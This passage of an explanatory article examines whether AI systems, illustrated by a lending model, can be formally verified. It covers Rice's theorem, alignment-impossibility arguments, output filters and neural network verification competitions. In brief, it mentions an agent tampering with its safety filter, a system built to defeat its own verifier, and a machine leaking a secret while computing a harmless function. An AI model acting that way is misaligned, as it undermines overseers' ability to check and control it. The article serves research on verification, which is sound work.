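Many papers nevertheless call transformers Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that the proofs often let the context window or the precision grow with the input, so they describe a family of ever larger models rather than a single deployed one. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with fixed precision and a window of a given length can solve the same problems as Turing machines with about that much memory, provided the window is at least as long as the input.

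When a text outgrows the window, other software has to choose what the model reads next. Cui and colleagues show that this choice determines what the whole system can compute:

- If the software replaces older text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system has a fixed amount of working memory, however long the input is.
- If the window slides along the text and the software adds each new token at the end, the text serves as memory, and the system has working memory proportional to the length of the input.
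- If the software can run arbitrary programs, for example in Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

Even a sliding window gives enough memory to simulate a machine for as many steps as the text has tokens. This can make robustness undecidable if the text can be any length, as with the always-answering programs described earlier. A lender can avoid the problem by limiting the free-text field to, say, 2,000 characters.

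Tools can make safety undecidable even when the application is short. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a language model that repeatedly sends a program to a computer to run and adds the result to its context. One agent in the paper's proofs runs a harmless program p on its input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe on an input exactly when p halts on it, and no algorithm can decide this for every input if p is a universal machine. The undecidability comes entirely from the tool, since the model itself always responds promptly.

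A lending agent could also use such a tool to run the earlier program that simulates M for one step per dollar of income. So if income has no upper limit, robustness at every income is undecidable for these agents too.

Real tools have limited storage, and developers usually set time limits, so strictly speaking even a language model with tools is finite. But the limits may be too high for any verifier to use. Franco and Gershenson find that safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete when the context, the values and the running time all have limits.

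### The cost of checking a run of T steps

A finite system with just 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states before it repeats one. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 40 trillion years. A verifier that waits for the repetition will always stop in theory, but it could take far too long to be useful.

If the system is limited to T steps and T is small, checking a single application is easy because the verifier can run the system. Checking every application in U(x) is much harder. The small lending network has two ReLU units and four linear cases. Running a two-unit network ten times in a row can produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of cases, and running it 50 times can produce 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. Many of these combinations may be impossible, and a good verifier will avoid checking them separately, but no known method avoids this growth for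 every network.

An agent's environment adds possibilities. If a tool or a customer can give any of ten replies at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible 50-step conversations, even if the agent is entirely predictable.

The formal results also depend on how the problem states the limit, because theorists measure the resources needed to solve a problem relative to the length of its description. A limit of a million steps takes a million symbols to write with one mark per step, but only 20 digits in binary. The table compares deciding whether a narrow network's run can reach a given region with deciding whether an encoder accepts at least one text.

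| Limit | Repeated network of width 4, limit on steps (Bournez and colleagues) | Transformer encoder, limit on text length (Sälzer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One mark per step or token | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Written as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If the number of steps, T, is written with one mark per step, a starting application is short evidence of a violation, and the verifier can check it by running the system for T steps. If T is written in binary, the run can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so this check can take exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem, but nobody has proved the same for NP-complete problems. Some questions about finite runs are therefore decidable but provably infeasible in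 the worst case.

Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of verification depends more on the number of layers or steps than on the number of units in each layer, since all the results in the table hold with four units per layer. They caution that a worst-case analysis doesn't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. Still, a lender who wants a guarantee has good reason to use a small number of steps between an application and its decision, and to fix that number in advance.

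## From Rice's theorem to claims about AI alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the objectives that people intended it to have. Several researchers have argued from Rice's theorem that no general method can verify this. The argument, which works equally well for robustness, runs as follows:

1. Every AI system is a program.
2. Whether a program is aligned depends only on what it does in response to each input.
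3. Some programs are aligned and others aren't.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a property like this.
5. So no general method can verify alignment.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and for robustness the premises are true of lending programs that accept incomes or texts of any size. But a method that fails for some programs can still work for the one a bank wants to use, so step 5 doesn't imply that developers can never prove a particular AI system aligned, although people often draw that conclusion.

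### Versions of the argument

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gave an early formal version. In each cycle, his agent chooses an action based on everything it has perceived and done so far, then receives a new input. A standard of behaviour is a set of acceptable histories, each of which must leave the agent at least one acceptable action. An agent meets the standard if it never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. Jilk argues that some agents meet the standard and others don't, then applies Rice's theorem.

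The proof has a small gap, because it never shows that any program can meet the standard. Suppose the standard required the agent to give the correct answer to the nth instance of the halting problem in cycle n. An acceptable action would exist in every cycle, but no program could always choose it, so a verifier could correctly reject every program. The theorem therefore needs the assumption that at least one program meets the standard. This assumption should hold for any standard that a developer would seriously propose.

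Jilk wanted researchers to stop using "language of certainty", such as "guarantee" and "prove", when discussing the safety of general AI. His case rests partly on Rice's theorem, but he also argues that a proof about an agent's actions doesn't guarantee their consequences, because nobody has a complete model of the physical world. A bank could prove that its decision on an application is robust without knowing whether the loan will ruin the applicant.

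In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program would harm people.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such results and concludes that proofs of perfect safety "cannot ever be obtained", partly because of the limits of deduction and partly because we don't know the axioms of the physical world. Rice's theorem doesn't support the word "ever", since some programs can be proved robust. For example, the lending program G is robust from $40,000 upwards, and anyone can prove it from G's single threshold. The point about the physical world is stronger and close to Jilk's, but it would apply even if every program were easy to verify.

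Brcic and Yampolskiy add that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Randomising the verifier isn't enough to get one. If a randomised verifier always stopped and was right about each program with a probability of at least 2/3, an ordinary algorithm could run it on every sequence of coin tosses and return the more probable verdict, which Rice's theorem rules out. A probabilistic guarantee must therefore claim less. For instance, if a bank picks 3,000 applicants at random and finds that its decision is robust for all of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of applicants from the same population get a decision that isn't robust, but it can't be certain about any individual applicant outside the sample.

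*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Scientific Reports*, assumes that people have already written down what they want. A computable "judge" takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. Even with this judge, Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a system satisfies the judge on every input. The paper also sketches a system that, like the program C, runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

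Melo and colleagues accept that these questions are decidable in principle for real computers, which have finite memory. But they argue that a verifier would need a much bigger computer than the system it checks, and that checking the verifier would take a bigger one still. This may be true of a verifier that must be right about every program the smaller computer can run, but a verifier for one kind of program can be tiny. For example, a verifier for a list of income thresholds only has to read the list.

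*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, states that verification is undecidable for systems that face an open-ended range of situations. For a fixed finite system, it is decidable but PSPACE-hard, so it may take impractically long in the worst case. The undecidability result uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. An algorithm can check a statement in any one of these structures, but they have no maximum size. Knowing that a system is finite therefore helps a verifier only if its size also has a fixed limit.

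### Verifying one system instead of all of them

A bank needs to verify the lending system it plans to use, not every possible program. Fox (2024) illustrates the difference in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the problem it solves is in NP, yet computer scientists have proved that 3-SAT and many other problems are in NP. Jilk likewise says that his theorem doesn't rule out proving by hand that a particular agent behaves well, and that the proof is easy for an agent that never acts.

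This objection is correct about Rice's theorem, but a proof may not exist even for a single system. If standard mathematics is free of contradictions, there is a specific lending program that is robust but can't be proved robust within standard mathematics.

The example uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of modern mathematics. An algorithm can list every proof from these axioms, one at a time. Let Z be a program that works through this list for n steps when an applicant's income is n dollars. Z refuses the application if it has found a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and approves it otherwise.

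Z always returns a decision. If ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it, Z approves every income and is robust at every income. If ZFC is inconsistent, Z finds a contradiction after k steps, for some k, so it approves an income of k − 1 dollars and refuses one of k dollars. Z is therefore robust at every income exactly when ZFC is consistent.

This equivalence has a short proof in ZFC. A proof in ZFC that Z is robust would therefore give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, Z is robust, but ZFC can't prove that it is.

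A stronger theory, made by adding to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, can prove that Z is robust. But we can then write a similar program that searches for contradictions in the stronger theory, and that theory can't prove the new program robust. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alan Turing studied what happens when we extend a theory this way repeatedly, each time adding the axiom that the current theory is consistent.

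Turing showed that, with well-chosen steps, every true statement of the form "this checkable condition holds for every whole number" becomes provable somewhere in the process. The claim that an always-answering program is robust at every income has this form, so if the claim is true, some extension proves it. But the process eventually continues past all the finite steps, and no algorithm can always tell which ways of continuing it are valid, so people can't hand the whole task over to a machine.

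Z shows that a single system can defeat a verifier that relies on a fixed set of axioms, but it is much less of a problem for a bank. Anyone who trusts proofs in ZFC already relies on ZFC being consistent, and so has good reason to believe that Z is robust. If the bank only needs robustness for incomes up to $1 million, it can run Z once on $1,000,001. An approval means that Z found no contradiction in that many steps, so it approves every lower income too. The bank would also reject Z before running this test, because a lending program has no reason to search for contradictions in set theory.

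### Properties that depend on how a system works

In a preprint, Fox objects to the second premise. He calls any set of machines a trait. He calls a trait semantic if it is an extensional property, the only kind that Rice's theorem covers, and syntactic if it isn't. Fox argues that intelligence, morality and containment are probably syntactic, so the theorem can't show that they are undecidable.

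His main argument concerns speed. Suppose every machine with some trait must answer within a computable time limit, which may depend on the length of the input. Adding enough idle steps to a machine with the trait makes it exceed the limit without changing the function it computes, so the trait is syntactic.

Fox then conjectures that intelligence and morality involve limits like this. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. His moral example is a self-driving bus carrying 20 schoolchildren, which has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. If the program takes too long to choose, the bus goes off the cliff, even if the program would eventually have reached a good answer.

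Fox uses "containment" to mean not leaking dangerous information. He notes that a machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then return a harmless output. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, even though the machine computes the same function as one that never wrote it. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to treat containment as a purely behavioural property, and that whether it is decidable remains an open question.

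The objection doesn't affect robustness as defined for the lending system, because that definition depends only on the system's decisions. Fox himself accepts that if everything we want from a machine is semantic, the combined requirement is undecidable whenever some machines meet it and others don't.

Adding a time limit doesn't make robustness decidable either. Suppose a bank requires every program to be robust on all texts and to answer in time proportional to the text's length. This requirement is syntactic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly, but whether a program meets it is still undecidable. Programs that simulate a machine for one step per character all meet the time limit, and no algorithm can decide which of them are robust.

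Fox offers a way to show that a syntactic trait is undecidable if it includes every machine for at least one function, plus a finite number of other machines. He suggests that this might settle the question for moral machines. But it can't if his conjecture about speed is right. Every function has machines that compute it too slowly, so a trait with a time limit excludes some machines for every function.

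Some restrictions on how a program works make verification possible, such as a fixed limit on its number of steps or a requirement that it consist of a list of income thresholds. Both exclude programs that can simulate a machine for longer as the input grows.

### Choosing systems that come with proofs

Developers can decide what goes into a machine rather than accept whatever program they are given. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that "we would be toast" if our task were to work out how to control a highly intelligent machine that was already finished. Melo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own theorem. They propose starting with a finite set of parts that are proven to be aligned, and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment.

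Some operations that preserve robustness are easy to find. Suppose two lending programs are robust at an application x. A third program that approves when both of them approve is also robust at x, because neither original decision changes anywhere in U(x). The same holds for a program that approves when at least one of them does, or when exactly one does. Starting from a few robust programs, the bank can build an infinite family of robust ones this way without verifying each from scratch.

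The family will leave out some robust programs. For example, one rule might approve incomes of $50,000 or more and another incomes below $50,000. Neither is robust at $50,000, but a program that approves when either rule does will approve everyone, so it is robust. No finite set of starting parts and operations can produce exactly the robust programs, because an algorithm could then confirm robustness by listing everything they produce. This isn't a serious loss if the family contains a program that is good enough for the bank, which is a practical question that Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

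Building systems this way is harder when they learn from data. Developers choose a network's structure and training data, but training sets the weights. Combining one-pass layers always gives a network that stops, as Melo and colleagues point out, but it doesn't always give one whose decisions are robust. Developers then have to prove robustness after training, or train the network so that its robustness is easier to prove. They must also produce a new proof every time they change the system, as Jilk adds, which is a lot of work for a product that changes every week.

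Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to stop after a finite number of steps, because a judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. A developer who puts a language model in a loop can create an agent that never stops, even if the model itself always does. They suggest a step counter that forces the agent into a final state, or a penalty for running too long that outweighs any reward.

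Melo and colleagues claim that requiring a system to always stop makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable, but this is not true in general. Z and the programs that simulate M for n steps all stop, yet no algorithm can decide for every one of these simulating programs whether it is robust. The claim does hold in the special case that Melo and colleagues work out, in which inputs also have a fixed length of L bits. Because the system always stops, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and show each result to the judge.

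How useful this is depends on L. A 32-bit income has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can test in 72 minutes at a million runs per second. Adding a text field of 100 characters, at eight bits each, multiplies the number of cases by 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable amount of time, but 2⁸⁰ steps take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

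Their other proposal is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any that the judge rejects with a safe one, so the system itself doesn't have to be verified. Jilk proposed a similar device, which he called a deontological governor. Developers would have to verify the filter only once, and it would keep working when they changed or retrained the system behind it. But it requires a standard that an algorithm can apply, and Jilk warns that the standard must also forbid the agent from tampering with the filter.

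A filter like this can enforce a rule about single decisions, such as "never approve an applicant with no income". Robustness is harder to enforce because it depends on how decisions on different applications compare. Suppose the filter checks the neighbouring incomes and refuses any application at which the system isn't robust. G refuses $29,999 and approves $30,000, so the filter refuses both. But the filtered system then refuses $30,000 and approves $30,001, so the violation has moved up by a dollar.

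In a preprint, Li and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can certify in advance that a system will keep a fixed goal forever. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every system in a class if, for each program, the class contains a system that simulates the program and switches goals if the program halts. Combining several verifiers doesn't help, because the combination is also an algorithm.

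A developer can avoid this result by using a class of systems that excludes such simulators, or by asking only about a fixed period. If a lending agent with a fixed memory handles 10,000 applications and then shuts down, its future is finite and the theorem doesn't apply, although checking every possible future may still be impractical. Li and colleagues infer from the theorem that people have to check systems while the systems are running. For an agent with a finite future, that advice needs another justification, such as the difficulty of a complete check or doubts about whether the written goal matches what people want.

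### A trilemma of soundness, completeness and speed

Even when verification is decidable, a bank wants the answer in a reasonable time. In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, argues that a verifier of alignment can have any two of three qualities, soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

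Agarwal supports this with two theorems, one of which concerns computation. For one-pass ReLU networks, a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. For systems that can simulate any machine, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete verifier that always stops. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision belong with the networks, not the Turing-complete systems. The computational theorem is enough to establish the trilemma for questions such as robustness. It doesn't extend to every non-trivial property, since running a network once shows whether it approves a particular application.

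The other theorem concerns evidence. A tractable verifier has time to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier must then return the same verdict for both, so it is unsound if it certifies them and incomplete if it rejects them.

This proof works only if the verifier is limited to testing the system on inputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, and a verifier that reads them can do much better. In Agarwal's own example, each system has one parameter θ and takes inputs from 0 to 1, returning 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal compares systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06, which differ only on inputs between those two values, and concludes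 that no verifier can tell them apart without trying an input there. But a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast.

Even without access to θ, a verifier can decide almost every case with one well-chosen input. If it tries 0.05, the system returns 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. The only aligned system that the verifier can't safely certify is the one with θ equal to 0.05, because for any finite set of inputs, some system with a slightly higher θ gives the same outputs. Agarwal also proves that a verifier with n inputs wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. However, this bound lets an adversary choose the limit for alignment after seeing which inputs the verifier will try, whereas a verifier that already knows the limit is 0.05 can try that value.

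The theorem about evidence is still relevant to people who can't inspect a system. Its proof assumes exactly the position of an applicant, or of a regulator who can only submit test applications. A regulator who can also read the program may learn much more, depending on the kind of program. For the class of all programs that always answer, reading the code adds very little to running it, but if the program is a list of thresholds, reading it is enough to determine whether its decisions are robust.

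Agarwal also reports an experiment in which a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units learned to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound verifier then calculated bounds on the output from the input ranges, one layer at a time. It certified the network on boxes covering up to 49% of this region, but not on larger ones. Agarwal presents this as confirming the theorem about evidence.

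It isn't, because this verifier reads the weights and covers infinitely many inputs at once. It failed on the larger boxes because its limits became too loose, or perhaps because the network does return less than 0.5 somewhere. Agarwal reports 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, which doesn't settle which explanation is right, but an exact method could. With two inputs, each of the 32 units switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier can check them all almost instantly.

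Agarwal recommends that developers who make a safety claim state which of the three qualities they gave up, which inputs and which requirement the remaining guarantee covers, and what it does not cover. This advice is useful whether or not the second theorem holds. "We found no violation in 10,000 tests" and "we proved that no violation exists for incomes from $40,000 to $60,000" are very different claims, even if a bank describes both systems as verified.

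## Proving that one decision is robust

No verifier can be right about every lending program. But an applicant only needs to know about one decision, and a lender can accept a verifier that sometimes gives no answer. Such a verifier certifies the decision on an application x if it proves that every application in U(x) gets the same decision as x. It reports a violation if it finds one that doesn't, and otherwise it abstains. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe these three outcomes in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* and give a time limit running out as one reason for abstaining.

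An abstention isn't evidence that a decision is fragile. The lender can then try a slower method or pass the application to a member of staff.

Dolcetti and colleagues note that incomplete methods, which calculate with approximations, are sound and fast enough for large networks, whereas complete methods are often too slow. They add that verification doesn't have to be repeated until the model changes. This is true for a property of the whole system, but a lender who wants a certificate for every decision has to run the verification again for each application, so speed matters much more.

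Suppose a lender's network reads two rescaled measurements of an applicant, x₁ and x₂, and calculates the score

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The lender approves the application if s is positive. An applicant at (1, 0.3) scores 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the lender approves. This network has only two ReLU units and four linear cases, few enough to check by hand. Practical verifiers handle networks with thousands of units, so they start by calculating bounds on the score instead of checking each case.

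### Interval bounds

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range. It starts with the range of each input and works through the network one layer at a time. For a unit with weights wₖ and bias b, whose inputs lie between ℓₖ and uₖ, the lowest possible weighted sum is

Σ wₖℓₖ (over the positive weights) + Σ wₖuₖ (over the negative weights) + b.

Swapping ℓₖ and uₖ gives the highest possible sum. The method then applies ReLU to both limits and moves on to the next layer.

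If both measurements can change by up to 0.2, x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.5. Then x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 1.1. ReLU changes none of these limits because they are all positive. The score is therefore at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since this range includes negative scores, the verifier abstains.

No applicant in U(x) has a score of −0.2, because the first unit returns 0.9 only if x₁ is 0.8 and the second returns 1.1 only if x₁ is 1.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although they have the same inputs. The error tends to grow with every layer, but the method takes little more computation than running the network twice.

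If there are more than two possible decisions, the verifier calculates bounds on the current decision's score minus each alternative's score. The decision is robust if all these differences stay positive.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can avoid this error by keeping each unit's formula as well as its range. Both units are active throughout U(x), so the score is

s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

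It therefore lies between 0.2 and 1.0, and the verifier certifies the approval.

This is exact only because neither unit switches between active and inactive inside U(x). Suppose x₁ may instead change by up to 0.8, and x₂ still by up to 0.2. The first unit is still always active, but z = x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −0.3 to 1.7, so the second unit may be active or inactive. Its output, max(0, z), is no longer a linear function of the inputs.

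Linear relaxation replaces such a unit with straight lines that enclose it. If z ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the output is never above the line that joins its values at the two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

Here the line is 0.85(z + 0.3). Substituting it into the score gives

s ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.85(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.15x₁ + 1.85x₂ − 0.255.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals −0.04. The verifier abstains again, though this lower limit is much closer to zero than the −1.4 from interval arithmetic.

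Certifying a refusal requires an upper limit on the score, and therefore a line below the second unit. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. With α = 0, the score is at most x₁ + x₂, which can be as high as 2.3. With α = 1, it is at most 2x₂, which never exceeds 1.0, the score's true maximum. The best slope depends on the unit and the application. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes step by step to make the limits as tight as it can.

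The same idea works for smooth activation functions. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of a unit's input into segments and uses the lowest and highest output on each segment as limits. Narrower segments give tighter limits, so the only cases the method cannot settle are the borderline ones described earlier, where the lowest margin is exactly 0.

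### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into parts and calculate new limits for each. This is called branch and bound, and it works as follows:

1. Calculate a lower limit for the score on the whole set. If it is above 0, certify the approval.
2. If not, run the network on the applications that look most likely to be refused. If the network refuses one, report the violation.
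3. If it doesn't, choose a unit that may be either active or inactive. Split the set into the part where the unit is active and the part where it is inactive, then repeat the steps for each part.
4. Certify the approval once every part has a lower limit above 0.

In the example where x₁ may change by up to 0.8, the relaxed score is lowest at (0.2, 0.1). The network's real score there is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so this point isn't a violation. The verifier therefore splits the second unit. Where the unit is active, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Where it is inactive, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. Both lower bounds are positive, so the verifier certifies the approval, which linear relaxation alone could not do.

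Now let both measurements change by up to 0.4. The relaxed score is lowest at (0.6, −0.1). The network's real score there is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the verifier has found a violation without splitting anything. The application (1, −0.1), which differs from the original only in x₂, also has a score of −0.2.

The table shows the lower limit that each method gives for the three perturbation sets.

| Changes allowed | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound | Outcome |
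|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 in both | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Certified |
| Up to 0.8 in x₁, 0.2 in x₂ | −1.4 | −0.04 | 0.2 | Certified after one split |
| Up to 0.4 in both | −1.0 | −0.25 | −0.2 | Violation found |

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, because splitting every unit that can switch leaves only the linear cases described earlier. There may be too many cases to check, so in practice the verifier has a time limit and abstains if time runs out.

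A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a unit. When both measurements could change by up to 0.2, interval arithmetic alone gave a lower limit of −0.2. If we cut the range of x₁ into four equal pieces, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.1 on each piece, which is enough to certify the approval. Splitting input ranges works well when few inputs can change. An image has too many pixels for this, so most verifiers split units for images.

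### What current verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties are robustness at one input, but others concern, for example, whether a controller keeps an aircraft safe. In 2025 the competition had eight teams, and its main track had 16 sets of instances, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 11 teams with 13 tools, and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 instances.

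Under the scoring rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. A guess that is right with probability p therefore earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, so guessing beats abstaining only if p is above 93.75%.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the sets, with the average limit where limits vary within a set.

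| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Generated images of a road | 500,000–68 million | 5 | About 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Small images, short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
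| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

Katz and colleagues verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Verification then took between seconds and days per instance, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve each of the 186 instances within two minutes.

The number of inputs that can change seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The networks that generate road images have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can change, and the winner solved all but one instance. The sets also differ in their properties and time limits, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the result is encouraging for a lender whose network takes in a few dozen numbers about each applicant.

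The people who propose the instances choose how hard they are, so a figure of 94% doesn't mean that a lender could settle 94% of its decisions. For the 100-class images, for example, they removed every case that basic linear relaxation could already settle. They also kept some cases with known violations to catch tools that wrongly certify them.

Ladner and colleagues also report on SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for violations and then tries linear relaxation, without any splitting. It solved 1,551 instances (46%). It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. The lack of splitting probably accounts for much of this difference, although removing easy cases exaggerates it and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

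A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The judges counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and 58 from another, but only one from the winner. These were either false claims or reported violations without a valid example. The tool Agate had 955, and its developer partly blamed its poor result on a late bug that spoiled the examples it returned.

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. A false certificate therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation. Two of the sets are designed to catch such errors. The organisers know the answers for one set, whose networks are built from 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. The other set contains violations placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them.

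Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on Anthropic's language models, and the judges recorded no wrong answers from it. But a competition tests a verifier on a finite list of instances, and a lender who relies on the tool's certificates needs it to be sound on other networks too.

All of these networks are tiny compared with modern language models. The largest in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and the two vision transformers have at most 76,000 each. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that large language models can have hundreds of billions. The transformers' proposers also simplified them by using only two or three layers and replacing one of the usual operations with one that is easier to verify. The competition's results give no reason to think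 that a lender could get such a certificate for a decision made by a full-sized language model.

A lender can still use a small network to classify the free-text field. One set of 1,080 instances, safeNLP, takes this approach. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proposers generated variations of a sentence by changing characters, words or the whole wording, and drew the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that a network with 128 ReLU units gives every point in the box the same class. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, many of which correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

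### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. One of the competition's sets uses a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch between active and inactive, without changing any output. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original, but a verifier has to split more units to prove it. Unlike robustness, ease of verification is not an extensional property, so developers can try to train networks that are both robust and easy to verify.

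Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to do this. At the end of the paper, they mention Rice's theorem and say they expect verifying arbitrary neural networks to be hard as well. They answer that developers can train networks to be verifiable, just as programmers can write programs to be verifiable. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to one-pass ReLU networks, but verifying them can take a lot of computation, and training them to be verifiable addresses that problem equally well.

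Their method bounds how quickly the score can change. If each input changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most ε times the largest possible sum of the absolute slopes. In the two-unit network, the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 2 when both units are active, 1 and 1 when only the first is, and −1 and 1 when only the second is. Their absolute values never sum to more than 2. Changing both measurements by up to 0.2 can therefore lower the score by at most 0.4, so the applicant's score stays at or above 0.2 and the approval is robust.

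This limit depends only on the weights, so the lender can calculate it once and use it for every applicant. Any approval with a score above 0.4 is robust to changes of up to 0.2 and needs no further verification.

With 500 hidden units, as in the paper's experiments, there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the sum of the slopes by semidefinite programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method. They add this limit to the quantity minimised during training, which favours weights that keep the limit low. The limit is valid at every stage of training, so the finished network already has its certificate.

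They tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and let every pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Their network misclassified 4.2% of the unchanged test images. The certificate guaranteed that no attack could make it misclassify more than 35%, and the strongest attack they tried made it misclassify about 16%. The true worst-case error rate is therefore between about 16% and 35%.

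The same certificate was close to useless for networks trained in other ways. One network, trained on attacked images, resisted the strongest attack better than Raghunathan and colleagues' network did, with an error of 11%, but the certificate couldn't prove a limit close to that. Even networks trained to be verifiable needed the right certificate. Raghunathan and colleagues compared their network with one that Kolter and Wong had trained using a certificate based on linear programming. The certificate used in training proved that error under attack was at most 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 26% for Kolter and Wong's. When the certificates were exchanged, those limits rose to 99% and 93%, which guarantee almost nothing. If a verifier abstains on most of a lender's decisions, the lender should therefore consider trying another method before concluding that the network is fragile.

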